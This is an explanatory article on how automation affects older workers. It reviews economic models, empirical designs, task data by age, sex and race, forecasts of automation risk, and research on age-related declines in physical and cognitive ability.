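# Automation and older workers: exposure to job loss, health limits and the tasks of the job

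## What does it mean to say that older workers are more exposed to automation?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. In recent decades it has mainly meant industrial robots and office computers, and since the early 2020s it has also included generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Automation could affect older workers, usually defined as people aged 55 and over, in two opposite ways. It may harm them more than younger workers, because their health is worse and they have fewer years to recover from losing a job. Or it may help them by taking over heavy work that would otherwise have forced them to stop working.

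Cole, Cowell and colleagues (2022) raise both expectations in the conclusion of *The Distribution of Occupational Tasks in the United States*, a study of how the content of American jobs varies with age, sex and race. They write that automation may displace older workers more readily than the young, since older workers already face discrimination and health limits make them less productive. They add that robots may particularly threaten the jobs of Black and Hispanic men over 55, who hold some of the most physically demanding jobs in the country, but that "lower physical task intensity may also lengthen their work lives". They test neither possibility, because their data describe what employed people do at each age but don't include who lost a job to a machine or retired later because of one.

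A job is "exposed" to automation if a technology can do its tasks, or if an employer is bringing in the technology to do them. In either case, the worker may still stay in the job for another ten years.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most research treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can do and some of which it cannot. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) applied this approach to computers. It defines a task as routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed instructions, and as nonroutine if people can do it but cannot say exactly how. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine by this definition, while steering a car through city traffic is nonroutine, even though most adults find it easy. Dividing routine and nonroutine tasks into manual and cognitive ones gives four kinds of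 task, for which the paper makes the following predictions.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make the worker more productive |
| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

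The right-hand column, which covers nonroutine tasks, is out of date. In 2003 neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, had played little part in the spread of computers, and Autor and colleagues mentioned them only in a footnote. Software of that kind now drafts legal text and drives taxis. The four categories still describe work well enough, but nonroutine tasks are no longer necessarily safe from automation.

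In the formal version of the argument, output is Q = (L_R + K)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and nonroutine labour, K is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. Because L_R and K are added together, a computer can replace routine labour unit for unit, and the price of computing determines what routine work can earn. As that price falls, firms use more K, and each hour of nonroutine labour produces more. Workers in the model respond by moving from routine to nonroutine tasks according to what they are relatively good at, and the move costs them nothing. That assumption is less plausible for older workers, because a bookkeeper who retrains at 60 has only a few years to earn back the cost, while one who retrains at 30 has decades.

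### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) separates two opposing effects of automation on the demand for labour. One is the displacement effect, which is the fall in the labour needed for the same output when machines take over tasks. Suppose that machines do 20 percent of an industry's tasks and a technical advance raises that to 28 percent. People's share of the tasks falls from 80 percent to 72, so the industry needs a tenth less labour for the same output. A displaced worker, by contrast, is a person whose employer has cut the job. The displacement effect need not produce displaced workers, because an industry can reduce its labour by a tenth by not replacing people who retire.

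The productivity effect, by contrast, raises demand for workers. Machines make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. The size of the effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a robot costs only slightly less than the worker it replaces, it creates almost no new demand and employment falls, but employment can rise if the saving is large enough.

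New technology also creates tasks that did not exist before, such as programming and maintaining robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting rise in demand for labour the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

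New kinds of work may also come too late for older workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares American industries between 1978 and 1998 by their exposure to automation, measured by how closely automation patents matched their occupations. By 1982, for each standard deviation of exposure, employment at firms already operating before 1977 was lower by about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 workforce. Employment at newer firms was higher by less than 1 percent of that workforce, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for this early shortfall is stronger than the evidence for the later recovery the paper describes at newer firms, which is statistically weak. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company. If new work does follow job losses with a long delay, a 35-year-old can wait ten years for it, but a 60-year-old may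 have retired by then.

Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, built age into the task model. Their model uses two numbers for each age group. The first is the share of the group's present tasks that a robot could take over. The second is the group's share of the new tasks divided by its share of the old ones. Suppose workers over 55 do 20 percent of the old tasks and pick up 10 percent of the new ones, while workers under 35 do 30 percent of the old and pick up 45 percent of the new. Their ratios would be 0.5 and 1.5. Based on German survey data, Deng and colleagues treat the share of tasks a robot could take over as equal across ages within an occupation, so in their model displacement affects young and old alike and any age gap comes from the new tasks.

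They expect young workers to do better there, for two reasons. Fluid abilities (speed and reasoning on unfamiliar problems) decline with age, and training a young worker brings returns over more years. They expect that there may be exceptions in occupations where experience helps people adapt. If this account is correct, older workers at a plant that adopts robots can do worse than younger ones even when their tasks are no easier to automate, and a measure of exposure based on present tasks would miss this.

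### From exposure to loss

A simple accounting device helps to keep the separate questions separate:

expected loss = E × S × C

Workers who are less exposed to automation can still have a larger expected loss from it. In an invented example, an older worker has a 20% chance that automation affects the job over some period, a 10% chance of leaving if it does, and a loss of two years' pay on leaving. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.10 × 2.0 = 0.04 years of pay, or about two weeks' wages. A younger colleague has a 30% chance that automation affects the job and the same 10% chance of leaving, but would lose only half a year's pay. That gives an expected loss of 0.015 years of pay, or about four working days. The older worker's exposure would have to fall to 7.5%, a quarter of the younger worker's, for the two expected losses to be equal.

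This average does not show how unevenly the loss is spread. Of a hundred such older workers, ninety-eight lose nothing and two lose two years' pay each. Multiplying the three averages can also mislead if the factors are correlated. If employers first automate the jobs of people who would struggle most to find another, the expected loss is larger than the product. The maximum value of C also falls with age, because a person two years from a pension cannot lose ten years of wages.

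S needs the most care because people leave jobs all the time, and older people leave them to retire. It has to mean the *extra* chance of leaving that automation brings, so it can be negative. Suppose a lifting machine lets a warehouse worker with a bad back carry on, and S is −0.05. With the older worker's other figures, the expected loss becomes 0.20 × −0.05 × 2.0 = −0.02, a gain of about a week's pay. This example illustrates the hopeful half of the claim by Cole and colleagues. The gloomy half amounts to E × S being larger for older workers than for younger ones. Theory does not settle whether S is positive or negative. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, point out that robots may relieve workers of strenuous and hazardous tasks, but may also quicken the pace of work and bring hazards of their own.

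### Two ways of measuring the effect

Employers do not adopt machines at random, so simply comparing plants with and without robots reveals little about the robots' effect. An event study lines up plants or workers by the date of adoption and compares them before and after that date with others that did not adopt. Deng and colleagues followed 116 German manufacturing plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, starting three years before each plant's adoption. They compared these with plants that never had robots, which they split at random into four groups, assigning each group one of the four adoption years as a notional starting point. The estimate for each year is the change in employment at the adopters minus the change at the others. If the two groups were already diverging before adoption, something besides the robots was affecting employment. The comparison excludes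 plants that adopted earlier because a plant that adopted in 2015 may still be adjusting in 2018, which would distort a comparison with a plant that adopts then. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to individual Dutch workers. Firms' spending on automation comes in lumps, so the study treated a large outlay as the event. The design gets close to S, but it cannot rule out that a plant bought robots because its managers foresaw a rise in orders. Effects on competitors can also bias the estimate. If a rival without robots loses business to the adopter and cuts staff, the adopter looks better by comparison, though jobs have disappeared.

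A shift-share design measures effects across a whole local labour market, including those on rival firms nearby. Acemoglu and Restrepo used it to study robots in 722 American commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that approximate local labour markets. They divided the economy into 19 industries, multiplied each industry's share of local employment by the growth in robots per thousand workers across that industry as a whole, and added the results. If car making gains 10 robots per thousand workers and every other industry gains none, a zone with 30 percent of its jobs in car making scores 3 and a zone with 5 percent scores 0.5. American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly, such as wage pressure from a union or a slump in Detroit, so the score alone can't isolate the effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an instrument, a substitute measure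 that tracks American robot adoption but should have no other connection with local jobs. They computed the same sum using robot growth in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, and local employment shares from 1970, before the spread of robots. They estimated that, from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, relative to a zone with no exposure.

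How far to trust such a figure depends on where the variation comes from. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) sets out two possible defences. The first is that robot growth across industries is as good as random with respect to local conditions. The weighted average of that growth is then as good as random too, however unusual the places with many car plants are. This defence requires many industries, because with only a few, robot growth could coincide with some other change by chance. The second is that places with more and less car making would have followed parallel paths without the robots. This defence fails if anything else affected the same places through the same industries.

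In Altindag and colleagues' analysis of 2004 to 2016, car making carries about 72 percent of the weight, so the 19 industries amount to roughly two independent shocks. They therefore rely on the second defence and add checks for booms and slumps in the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry does not drive their earlier results. Even so, shift-share findings about older workers in the later period come largely from areas that build cars. These findings also compare areas rather than individual workers, so if more people over 55 retire in an exposed area, the estimate alone cannot show whether machines had affected their own jobs.

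## Do older workers hold the jobs that machines can do?

Older Americans are about as likely as younger ones to do routine work. Belbase and Chen (2019), in *How Did Computerization Since the 1980s Affect Older Workers?*, classified American occupations as routine or nonroutine and tracked the share of each age group in routine jobs from 1979 to 2017. In 1979, 53.5 percent of workers aged 55 to 64 had routine jobs, compared with 55.1 percent of those aged 25 to 54. By 2017 the figures were 38.0 and 35.7 percent. Both groups moved out of routine work in large numbers, but older workers did so slightly more slowly and went from being slightly less likely than younger workers to have routine jobs to slightly more likely.

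Belbase and Chen conclude that computers affected older workers much as they affected everyone else, partly because the age groups had become more alike. In 1979 older workers were little more than half as likely as younger ones to have a college degree (11.5 percent compared with 20.8 percent). By 2017 the shares were 31.8 and 38.9 percent. The gap in computer use shrank from about 12 percentage points in the late 1990s to 2 points by 2012.

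A surplus of two percentage points is weak evidence that age itself exposes people to automation. The differences among older workers are much larger.

### Task scores by age, sex and race

Cole and colleagues measured these differences by linking two American sources. O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, rates what each occupation requires. The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, records who works in it. Cole and colleagues gave each of 13.2 million employed respondents aged 16 to 67, surveyed between 2005 and 2019, the scores of his or her occupation on five kinds of task:

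- **Analytical** (nonroutine cognitive): analysing data, thinking creatively, interpreting information for others.
- **Interpersonal** (nonroutine cognitive): maintaining relationships, guiding and coaching people.
- **Routine cognitive**: repeating the same tasks, being exact, following a set structure.
- **Routine manual**: controlling machines, keeping pace with equipment, making repetitive motions.
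- **Nonroutine physical**: operating vehicles, handling objects, using manual dexterity and spatial orientation.

To compare 2005 with 2019, they averaged the scores for each combination of single year of age, sex and four racial or ethnic groups, which gives 416 groups in each year. They then ranked the groups on each task within each year and converted the ranks to percentiles. The figure for a wider age band is the median of the percentile ranks within it. For example, white men aged 55 to 67 had analytical ranks between 77 and 91 in 2005, depending on their exact age, with a median of 83. The ranks for that age band in 2005 and 2019 were as follows.

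| Ages 55–67 | Analytical | Interpersonal | Routine cognitive | Routine manual | Nonroutine physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 83 → 84 | 89 → 86 | 13 → 5 | 39 → 53 | 54 → 67 |
| Black men | 43 → 34 | 38 → 27 | 46 → 39 | 76 → 76 | 82 → 78 |
| Asian men | 66 → 68 | 59 → 57 | 31 → 35 | 56 → 52 | 55 → 58 |
| Hispanic men | 34 → 33 | 40 → 32 | 16 → 21 | 83 → 84 | 82 → 88 |
| White women | 65 → 70 | 67 → 69 | 81 → 80 | 13 → 15 | 9 → 11 |
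| Black women | 31 → 39 | 35 → 42 | 56 → 85 | 28 → 31 | 35 → 23 |
| Asian women | 68 → 57 | 60 → 56 | 76 → 79 | 45 → 30 | 38 → 26 |
| Hispanic women | 14 → 19 | 14 → 21 | 21 → 57 | 46 → 52 | 35 → 40 |

In 2019, older Hispanic men ranked 84th in routine manual work and older White women ranked 15th. In routine cognitive work, which office software took over first, older Black women ranked 85th and older White men ranked 5th. Industrial robots and payroll software therefore threaten the jobs of different groups of older people, and an average for everyone aged 55 and above describes few of them.

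These scores are assigned by occupation, so a 62-year-old nurse gets the same score as a 25-year-old nurse, even if the younger one does most of the lifting. For routine tasks, German data from Deng and colleagues suggest that ignoring such differences within an occupation matters little.

Some of the paper's claims about change do not match its figures. In the abstract, Cole and colleagues write that routine manual tasks "increased dramatically" for workers aged 55 to 67, except for Asian men and women. Only White men had a large rise, from the 39th percentile to the 53rd. Hispanic women rose by 6 percentiles, Black women by 3, White women by 2 and Hispanic men by 1, while Black men did not change. Cole and colleagues also swap two of the largest changes in the text. In routine cognitive work, Hispanic women rose by 36 percentiles and Black women by 29, not the reverse. The swap is harmless,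 but the error in the abstract matters more, because they return to rising routine manual work in their conclusion, just before suggesting that automation may displace older workers first.

### What the ranks can hide

Older White men can move up the percentile ranking for routine manual work without doing more of it, if other groups move down. Between 2005 and 2019, White men aged 35 to 44 fell from the 63rd to the 48th percentile, and those aged 45 to 54 fell from the 61st to the 51st. Belbase and Chen's figures are shares of workers rather than ranks, and they show older Americans leaving routine jobs over the longer period.

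Comparing the same age band in two years also means comparing different people. People aged 55 to 67 in 2019 were 41 to 53 in 2005, so the 2005 figures for ages 35 to 54 roughly show where their generation started. White men in that generation fell from roughly the 61st to 63rd percentile in routine manual work in 2005 to the 53rd in 2019. The apparent rise of 14 percentiles comes from comparing them with an older generation that ranked lower at the same age. Black women's rise of 29 percentiles in routine cognitive work also shrinks when we follow one generation, because Black women aged 35 to 54 already ranked between the 74th and 83rd percentiles in 2005. For Hispanic women, the change shrinks from 36 percentiles to about 10.

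The appendix splits each change into two parts, one from changes in which occupations people hold and one from changes in what those occupations involve. White men's rise in routine manual work comes entirely from the first part (+15), slightly offset by the second (−1). Cole and colleagues describe the first part as workers moving between occupations, but one generation replacing another would produce it too, even if nobody changed jobs. For Hispanic women, by contrast, changes in what occupations involve account for 32 of the 36 percentiles, so much of their rise reflects new O*NET ratings of existing occupations.

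The same problem affects Cole and colleagues' curves of task content against age, which pool all the years from 2005 to 2019. In these curves, White women start near the 25th percentile for routine cognitive work and climb to the 90th by their early sixties. This climb seems to reflect when the women were born more than how old they are. White women who were 35 to 54 in 2005 ranked between the 82nd and 88th percentiles that year and at the 80th in 2019, so they did not move further into clerical work as they aged. Younger White women had meanwhile moved away from such work, with those aged 35 to 44 falling from the 82nd percentile in 2005 to the 54th in 2019.

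Another difficulty is that the survey covers only people in work. Suppose that half of a hundred men aged 50 do warehouse jobs with a physical score of 8, and the other half do office jobs with a score of 2. Their average is 5. By 62, half of the warehouse men have left work with bad backs, and a fifth of the office men have also stopped working. The average among those still employed is now 4.3, although nobody moved to lighter work.

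This survivor problem makes the downward slope for White men hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect promotion to desk jobs and some may reflect early exit. The flat profile for Hispanic men is easier to interpret in one respect, because if nearly all of them do heavy work, the average barely changes however many leave. For the same reason, the profile doesn't show how many have left, and that number is needed to judge whether a robot could have kept them in work.

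Automation can also cause older workers to leave employment, which makes those still in the sample look safer than their age group was. *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (NBER, 2021) reports that Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis found that poor computer skills raised older workers' retirement rate by more than one percentage point a year when computers reached their jobs after 1984. *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, an OECD working paper, likewise links greater exposure to digital technology in Finland with more older workers leaving employment. Only data that follow the same people over time can separate those who changed jobs from those who stopped working.

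### Why shrinking occupations grow old

Where older workers do cluster in routine jobs, the decline of those jobs may be the reason. If a typing pool stops hiring and all its typists stay, their average age rises by a year every year. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*, argue that declining occupations in general age in this way. Older workers have reason to stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere, while young people have reason not to enter. Firms add to the effect by hiring young people into growing occupations instead.

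Autor and Dorn studied 330 American occupations between 1980 and 2005, when the average age of workers rose by 3.3 years. For every percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years. The share of workers under 30 fell by 2.7 percentage points, while the share aged 30 to 54 rose by 2.0 and the share aged 55 to 64 by 0.7. These figures are better evidence that fewer young people entered shrinking occupations than that older workers stayed in them longer, because a halt in hiring would raise the older share even if older workers left at their usual rate.

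Autor and Dorn also scored each occupation by how routine its tasks were in 1980, relative to its manual tasks. Clerical and accounting jobs made up six of the ten most routine occupations. In an occupation one standard deviation more routine than average, the average age of workers rose by about 0.6 years more than in the rest over the 25 years. Most of that effect remained after they allowed for changes in the occupation's size. Computers may not be the whole cause, since firms were also moving routine work abroad.

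Lewandowski, Keister and colleagues (2017), in *Routine and Ageing?*, repeated the analysis for 12 European countries from 1998 to 2010. Occupations with more routine work aged faster in seven of them, including Germany, Poland and Denmark. In Austria they tended to age more slowly, though the estimate is imprecise. Shrinking occupations aged faster in only four countries, and in Austria, Denmark and Poland growing occupations aged faster.

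Pensions probably explain part of the difference. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, the share of all Europeans aged 55 to 64 who had a highly routine job rose by 1.1 percentage points, while it fell by 6.5 points among those aged 25 to 34. Lewandowski and colleagues relate this to pension reforms that kept older people at work. The employment rate at ages 55 to 64 rose by 14.2 points, and some of the people who stayed on had routine jobs. The average age in an occupation can therefore rise because a government raised the retirement age, even if automation has not affected the occupation. The reforms also change who is in the sample by keeping people in work who would otherwise have left, which is the reverse of the survivor problem.

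Some routine workers grow old in a declining occupation. To study where the others go, Autor and Dorn compared 722 American commuting zones by how much routine work each had at the start of a decade. They divided nonroutine jobs into a high-paid half, mostly professional and technical, and a low-paid half, mostly services and labouring, which paid about a quarter less than routine jobs. The table gives the estimated ten-year change, in percentage points of each group's employment, in a zone with 10 points more routine work than another.

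| | Routine jobs | High-paid nonroutine | Low-paid nonroutine |
|---|---|---|---|
| College, aged 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| College, aged 55–64 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| No college, aged 16–29 | −4.6 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| No college, aged 55–64 | −2.3 | −1.9 | +4.2 |

As routine work shrank, young people with some college education moved into better jobs, while older people with the same education moved into worse ones. Older people without any college education became less common in both the better jobs and the routine ones. Age mattered even though routine jobs shrank faster among the young.

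Autor and Dorn's findings are gloomier than those of Belbase and Chen, who found that older workers entered nonroutine cognitive jobs at roughly the same rate as everyone else. Both can be right, because Belbase and Chen describe the whole country, where rising education helped older workers get better jobs, while Autor and Dorn compare places that had more routine work to lose with places that had less. Neither study follows individuals, so a larger share of older workers in low-paid jobs could mean that bookkeepers became cleaners late in their careers, or that bookkeepers retired while cleaners kept working because they could not afford to stop.

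### Forecasts of risk by age

In the 2010s several researchers tried to estimate the probability of each job being automated. They built on an expert assessment that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made in 2013. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, extended it to individual jobs in 32 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They matched the experts' assessments to Canadian workers in an international skills survey, because the Canadian data record occupations in fine detail. They then estimated how far a job's assessment depended on tasks that were difficult for machines, such as persuading people, caring for them or working with one's hands in cramped spaces, and applied the result to workers in the other countries. They estimated that about 14 percent of jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability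 of automation above 70 percent.

The risk of automation was U-shaped by age, higher among young and older workers than among those in between. The OECD paper, as quoted by the New Zealand financial news site interest.co.nz, found that the peak was far more pronounced among the young, so automation was more likely to cause youth unemployment than early retirement. In a 2019 talk with the same title as the paper, Quintini linked young people's risk to the disappearance of student jobs and entry-level positions.

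*The Twin Threats of Aging and Automation*, from the insurance and consulting group Marsh & McLennan, was more alarming. It applied Frey and Osborne's scores to workers aged 50 to 64 in 15 countries and put older workers at "mid-to-high risk" of displacement, with the highest risk in China and Vietnam and the lowest in Canada and Australia. Its analysts considered whether machines would merely fill the jobs that retirees left, but thought older workers would still lose out because many lacked digital skills and had trouble finding new work. The country ranking is doubtful because the scores treat a machine operator in Vietnam as identical to one in Canada. Quintini's talk attributes about half of the difference in automation risk between Canada and other countries to people in the same occupation doing different tasks, which the scores don't capture.

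The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) later compared the 2018 scores with employment in 21 countries and 38 occupations from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. The scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but were a poor guide to which would shrink. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs at high risk of automation, yet their occupation grew second-fastest of the 38. Countries with riskier jobs also did not have slower employment growth.

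The OECD found that time spent with the same employer, adjusted for workers' ages, fell more in occupations at higher risk of automation, especially among older workers. The average effect was small, about one month over seven years for each 10 points of risk. Shorter tenure could mean that long-serving workers lost their jobs or retired, but it could also mean that employers hired older newcomers, so it is not a measure of displacement.

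In *How Will Emerging Computers Affect Older Workers by 2040?*, Belbase and Eschtruth (2020) expected education and social skills to matter more than age, because education levels were now similar across age groups and social skills tend to improve with age. They wrote before generative AI. Lane (2024) points out in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?* that this technology can also take over the nonroutine cognitive tasks of graduates in office jobs.

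## How far do health and declining abilities limit what older workers can do?

Cole and colleagues thought automation might displace older workers first, partly because health limits make them less productive. Strength, stamina and some mental abilities do decline well before retirement age, but whether the work suffers depends on which abilities the job uses and what the worker has learned by then.

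### Which abilities fade before retirement

Westerståhl, Jörnåker and colleagues (2025), in *Rise and Fall of Physical Capacity in a General Population*, followed 427 Swedes born in 1958 and tested them at up to five ages between 16 and 63. They estimated stamina mainly from tests on an exercise bicycle, muscular endurance from how many times people could bench-press a fixed weight, and power from how high they jumped.

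| | Age at peak (men / women) | Loss from peak to 63 (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Stamina (litres of oxygen per minute) | 35 / 36 | 33% / 30% |
| Muscular endurance | 36 / 34 | 35% / 32% |
| Jump height | 27 / 19 | 41% / 48% |

Much of the loss in physical ability comes late. Men managed about 53 bench presses at their peak, 46 at age 50 and 34 at age 63. Differences between people also grow with age. By the study's estimates, a typical person's jump differed from the average for his or her sex by about 8 percent at 16 and about 18 percent at 63, so an average for 60-year-olds is a poor guide to any one of them. Grip strength holds up somewhat longer. *Grip strength performance from 9431 participants of the GenoFit study* found that it starts to decline at about 50 in men and 45 in women, and falls faster after 60.

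Fluid mental abilities, such as working memory and reaction speed, decline steadily from a person's twenties or thirties, according to the research that Belbase, Sanzenbacher and Gillis (2015) review in *Does Age-Related Decline in Ability Correspond with Retirement Age?* More educated people lose these abilities at the same rate as everyone else. Crystallised abilities, or accumulated knowledge, last much longer, and some keep growing. *Predictors of literacy in adulthood* cites a very large study of Dutch speakers in which age accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in vocabulary size and education for less than 4 percent.

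Reading and arithmetic skills, which many jobs require, peak in middle age. In *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) used tests that 3,263 Germans took twice, three and a half years apart. The changes in scores between the two sittings implied that literacy rises until 46 and then declines slightly, while numeracy rises until 41 and then falls more steeply. Literacy appears to fall from the age of 20 if we compare Germans of different ages at a single date, but that comparison mixes ageing with differences between generations.

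The averages also depend on practice. Among workers who used a skill more often than the median, average scores did not decline up to age 65, the oldest in the data. Among the others, decline began in the mid-thirties. Hanushek and colleagues measured use at the first test, before the changes they were trying to explain. Even so, people whose skills were already declining may have chosen work that needed less reading. If practice preserves skills, software that takes over a clerk's calculations could weaken the clerk's skills and make it harder to find other work later.

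### Errors on a truck assembly line

Older workers' output is harder to measure than their abilities. Wages often rise with seniority regardless of output, and supervisors' ratings may reflect prejudice about age. Comparing companies can also mislead, because successful firms grow and hire young people, which makes a young workforce look like the cause of the success.

*Productivity and age* (Börsch-Supan and Weiss, 2007) studies a Mercedes-Benz truck plant in Wörth, Germany, that avoids most of these problems. The conveyor belt sets the pace and the design fixes the product, so teams differ only in the errors they make. Inspectors at the end of the line record each error and give it a weight, from 5 to 95, that reflects the cost of fixing it. A team's daily score is the sum of these weights. The data cover 8,564 errors made by 3,824 workers in 100 teams over 973 working days between 2003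 and 2006.

The plant recorded errors by team, not by person, but the teams changed from day to day as people fell ill, went on holiday or filled in elsewhere. Börsch-Supan and Weiss used these changes to estimate each worker's contribution. They compared each team with itself on other days, so the results do not depend on whether managers gave older workers the easier stations.

Börsch-Supan and Weiss found no decline in productivity up to at least age 60. Older workers made more errors, but less severe ones. The researchers suggest that errors mostly happen when something has gone wrong and there is little time to fix it, and that experienced workers know which mistakes they must avoid.

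The finding that errors become less severe with age is more believable than the estimated size of the effect. The yearly estimates add up to a fall of about 11.5 points in the severity of a worker's average error between the ages of 25 and 55, but the average error at the plant had a severity weight of only 11. Workers also aged as the study went on, so any general fall in severity over those years would look like an effect of age. Börsch-Supan and Weiss argue against this, reporting that the plant's technology and organisation did not change in that time and that the overall number and severity of errors stayed level.

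The comparison of whole teams separates age from experience. Older teams made costlier errors than younger teams with the same average length of service, while longer service was linked to less costly errors among teams of the same average age. For people who grew old at the plant, the two effects roughly cancelled out. But someone who loses a job late in life and starts at a new plant at 50 has the disadvantage of age without the benefit of experience. The disadvantage of age appears only in teams with an average age below 45. Between 45 and 55 the estimate is close to zero and imprecise, and few teams had an average age above 55.

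Only about 5 percent of the workers were over 55, since many people that age had retired or moved to better jobs. Comparing each worker's performance over time removes the effect of lasting differences between those who stayed and those who left, but it cannot show how those who left would have performed had they stayed. Because the pace of work was fixed, the study also provides little evidence about speed, although older workers coped with busier days at least as well as younger ones.

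### Two models of what a job requires

The truck plant results fit a compensation model, in which experience makes up for weakness. In this model, a worker can hold the job if the weighted total, Σ w_k a_k, reaches some standard, where a_k is the worker's score on ability k and w_k is the importance of that ability to the job. Knowing which errors to avoid can then offset slower hand movements.

In the threshold model, by contrast, the worker needs a_k ≥ r_k for every essential ability, where r_k is the level the job requires. A roofer who can no longer balance cannot compensate with greater knowledge of roofing.

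Suppose two warehouse workers are scored out of ten for lifting, speed and knowledge of the job. The older worker scores 3, 6 and 9, and the younger one scores 8, 7 and 3. If the job requires at least 5 for lifting, the older worker cannot hold it under the threshold model. Under the compensation model with equal weights, both workers total 18 and are equally good.

If a machine now takes over the lifting, the older worker passes the threshold and leads by 15 to 10 on the remaining abilities. But suppose the new equipment also makes most of the old knowledge useless, so that the older worker's knowledge score falls from 9 to 3. The younger worker, who had little of that knowledge, stays at 3, and the totals become 9 and 10. The same machine can therefore help people who were excluded by a physical demand and remove the advantage of those who relied on experience.

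Lopez Garcia, Maestas and Mullen (2025), in *Aging and work capacity*, estimated how many jobs people could do under each kind of rule. In 2018 they asked Americans aged 35 to 71 to rate themselves on the 52 abilities that O*NET scores for each occupation, using the same scales. For arm and hand steadiness, for example, level 2 is enough to light a candle and level 6 to cut facets in a diamond. They analysed the answers of 1,934 people.

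Their strict measure counts an occupation as possible only if the person meets every important requirement. Under the generous measure, meeting 88 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance, is enough. They suggest that the strict measure may suit people applying for a new job, who have to show they can do all of it, and the generous one may suit people already in a job, who can draw on experience.

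On average, people could do 39 percent of the jobs at their level of education by the strict measure and 70 percent by the generous one. Among those with a health problem that limited their work, the figures were 27 and 56 percent. Neither measure declined with age after 45. The sample includes people who had stopped working, so the lack of decline is not explained by less able people leaving work.

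Lopez Garcia and colleagues attribute the flat profile to the low demands of most jobs. Self-rated physical ability fell from 4.5 on a seven-point scale among people in their late thirties to 3.8 among those aged 65 to 71, while the average requirement across all jobs was only about 1.3. That comparison makes work look easier than it is, because abilities that an occupation does not need count as zero in the average. Under the strict measure, a single demanding requirement can rule a person out.

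The self-ratings may also understate the decline. Self-rated physical ability fell by about 16 percent, while the Swedish tests showed losses of 30 to 48 percent. The scales are not comparable, but people may rate themselves too highly because they compare themselves with others their own age. Lopez Garcia and colleagues found that accounting for personality traits linked to overconfidence did not change their results, but this check would not detect a standard of comparison that shifts with age.

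The measure does help to predict what people do. By the generous measure, people who could do every job at their level of education were 23 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force than those who could do none, or 11 points after allowing for health. Among workers aged 55 to 64, the expectation of working full-time past 65 was 15 points higher for those who could do every job than for those who could do none. General health ratings were almost no help in predicting that expectation. The match between the person and the demands of the job therefore seems to matter separately from health, as it must if changing those demands is to lengthen careers.

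### Which occupations rely on abilities that fade

Belbase and colleagues built an index to find the occupations where ageing should matter most. For each occupation, they added up O*NET's importance scores for the abilities that decline by the early to mid-sixties, then divided the sum by the total for all abilities important to the job. In their example, a budget analyst needs 12 abilities with scores that sum to 50. Three of these abilities decline early and account for 14 points, so the index is 28 percent.

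About 56 percent of blue-collar workers were in occupations in the top quarter of the index, compared with 10 percent of white-collar workers, including airline pilots and police detectives. Workers at the 90th percentile of the index were 5.7 percentage points more likely to retire before 65 than those at the 10th, after the researchers allowed for health, education, pensions and layoffs. Once they included the index, whether a job was blue-collar or white-collar made no further difference to the likelihood of retiring before 65.

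This gap is modest, but it may understate the problem because the sample includes only people who were still working at about 58, which leaves out, for example, a roofer who had to stop at 52. Belbase and colleagues also treat stamina as an ability that lasts because active people keep most of it, but people in the Swedish study had lost about a third of theirs by 63. That study followed the general population rather than people in physically demanding jobs, so it does not disprove their view, but the index may underestimate how hard some tiring jobs become with age. The link between the index and disability benefits disappeared when the researchers controlled for health and other circumstances, which suggests that declining abilities more often lead to ordinary retirement than to a disability claim.

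### When a machine takes over the lifting

Suppose ten people in a warehouse spend 60 percent of their hours lifting, and a machine takes over all the lifting. Someone who couldn't do the job before because of a bad back now can. But the remaining tasks take only 40 percent of the old hours, so the warehouse needs four workers instead of ten to produce the same output.

If output grows, the warehouse needs more people. The number needed after automation is N × (1 − s) × Y, where N is the number of workers at the start, s is the share of their time spent on the automated task, and Y is the new output divided by the old. With ten workers who spent 60 percent of their time lifting, that is 10 × 0.4 × Y, so output has to rise to 2.5 times its old level to keep all ten. If lifting had taken only 20 percent of their time, a 25 percent rise would be enough. If workers also have to tend the machine,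 and this takes a fifth of the hours that lifting used to take, the warehouse needs 5.2 workers at the old output, and output has to rise to about 1.9 times its old level to keep everyone.

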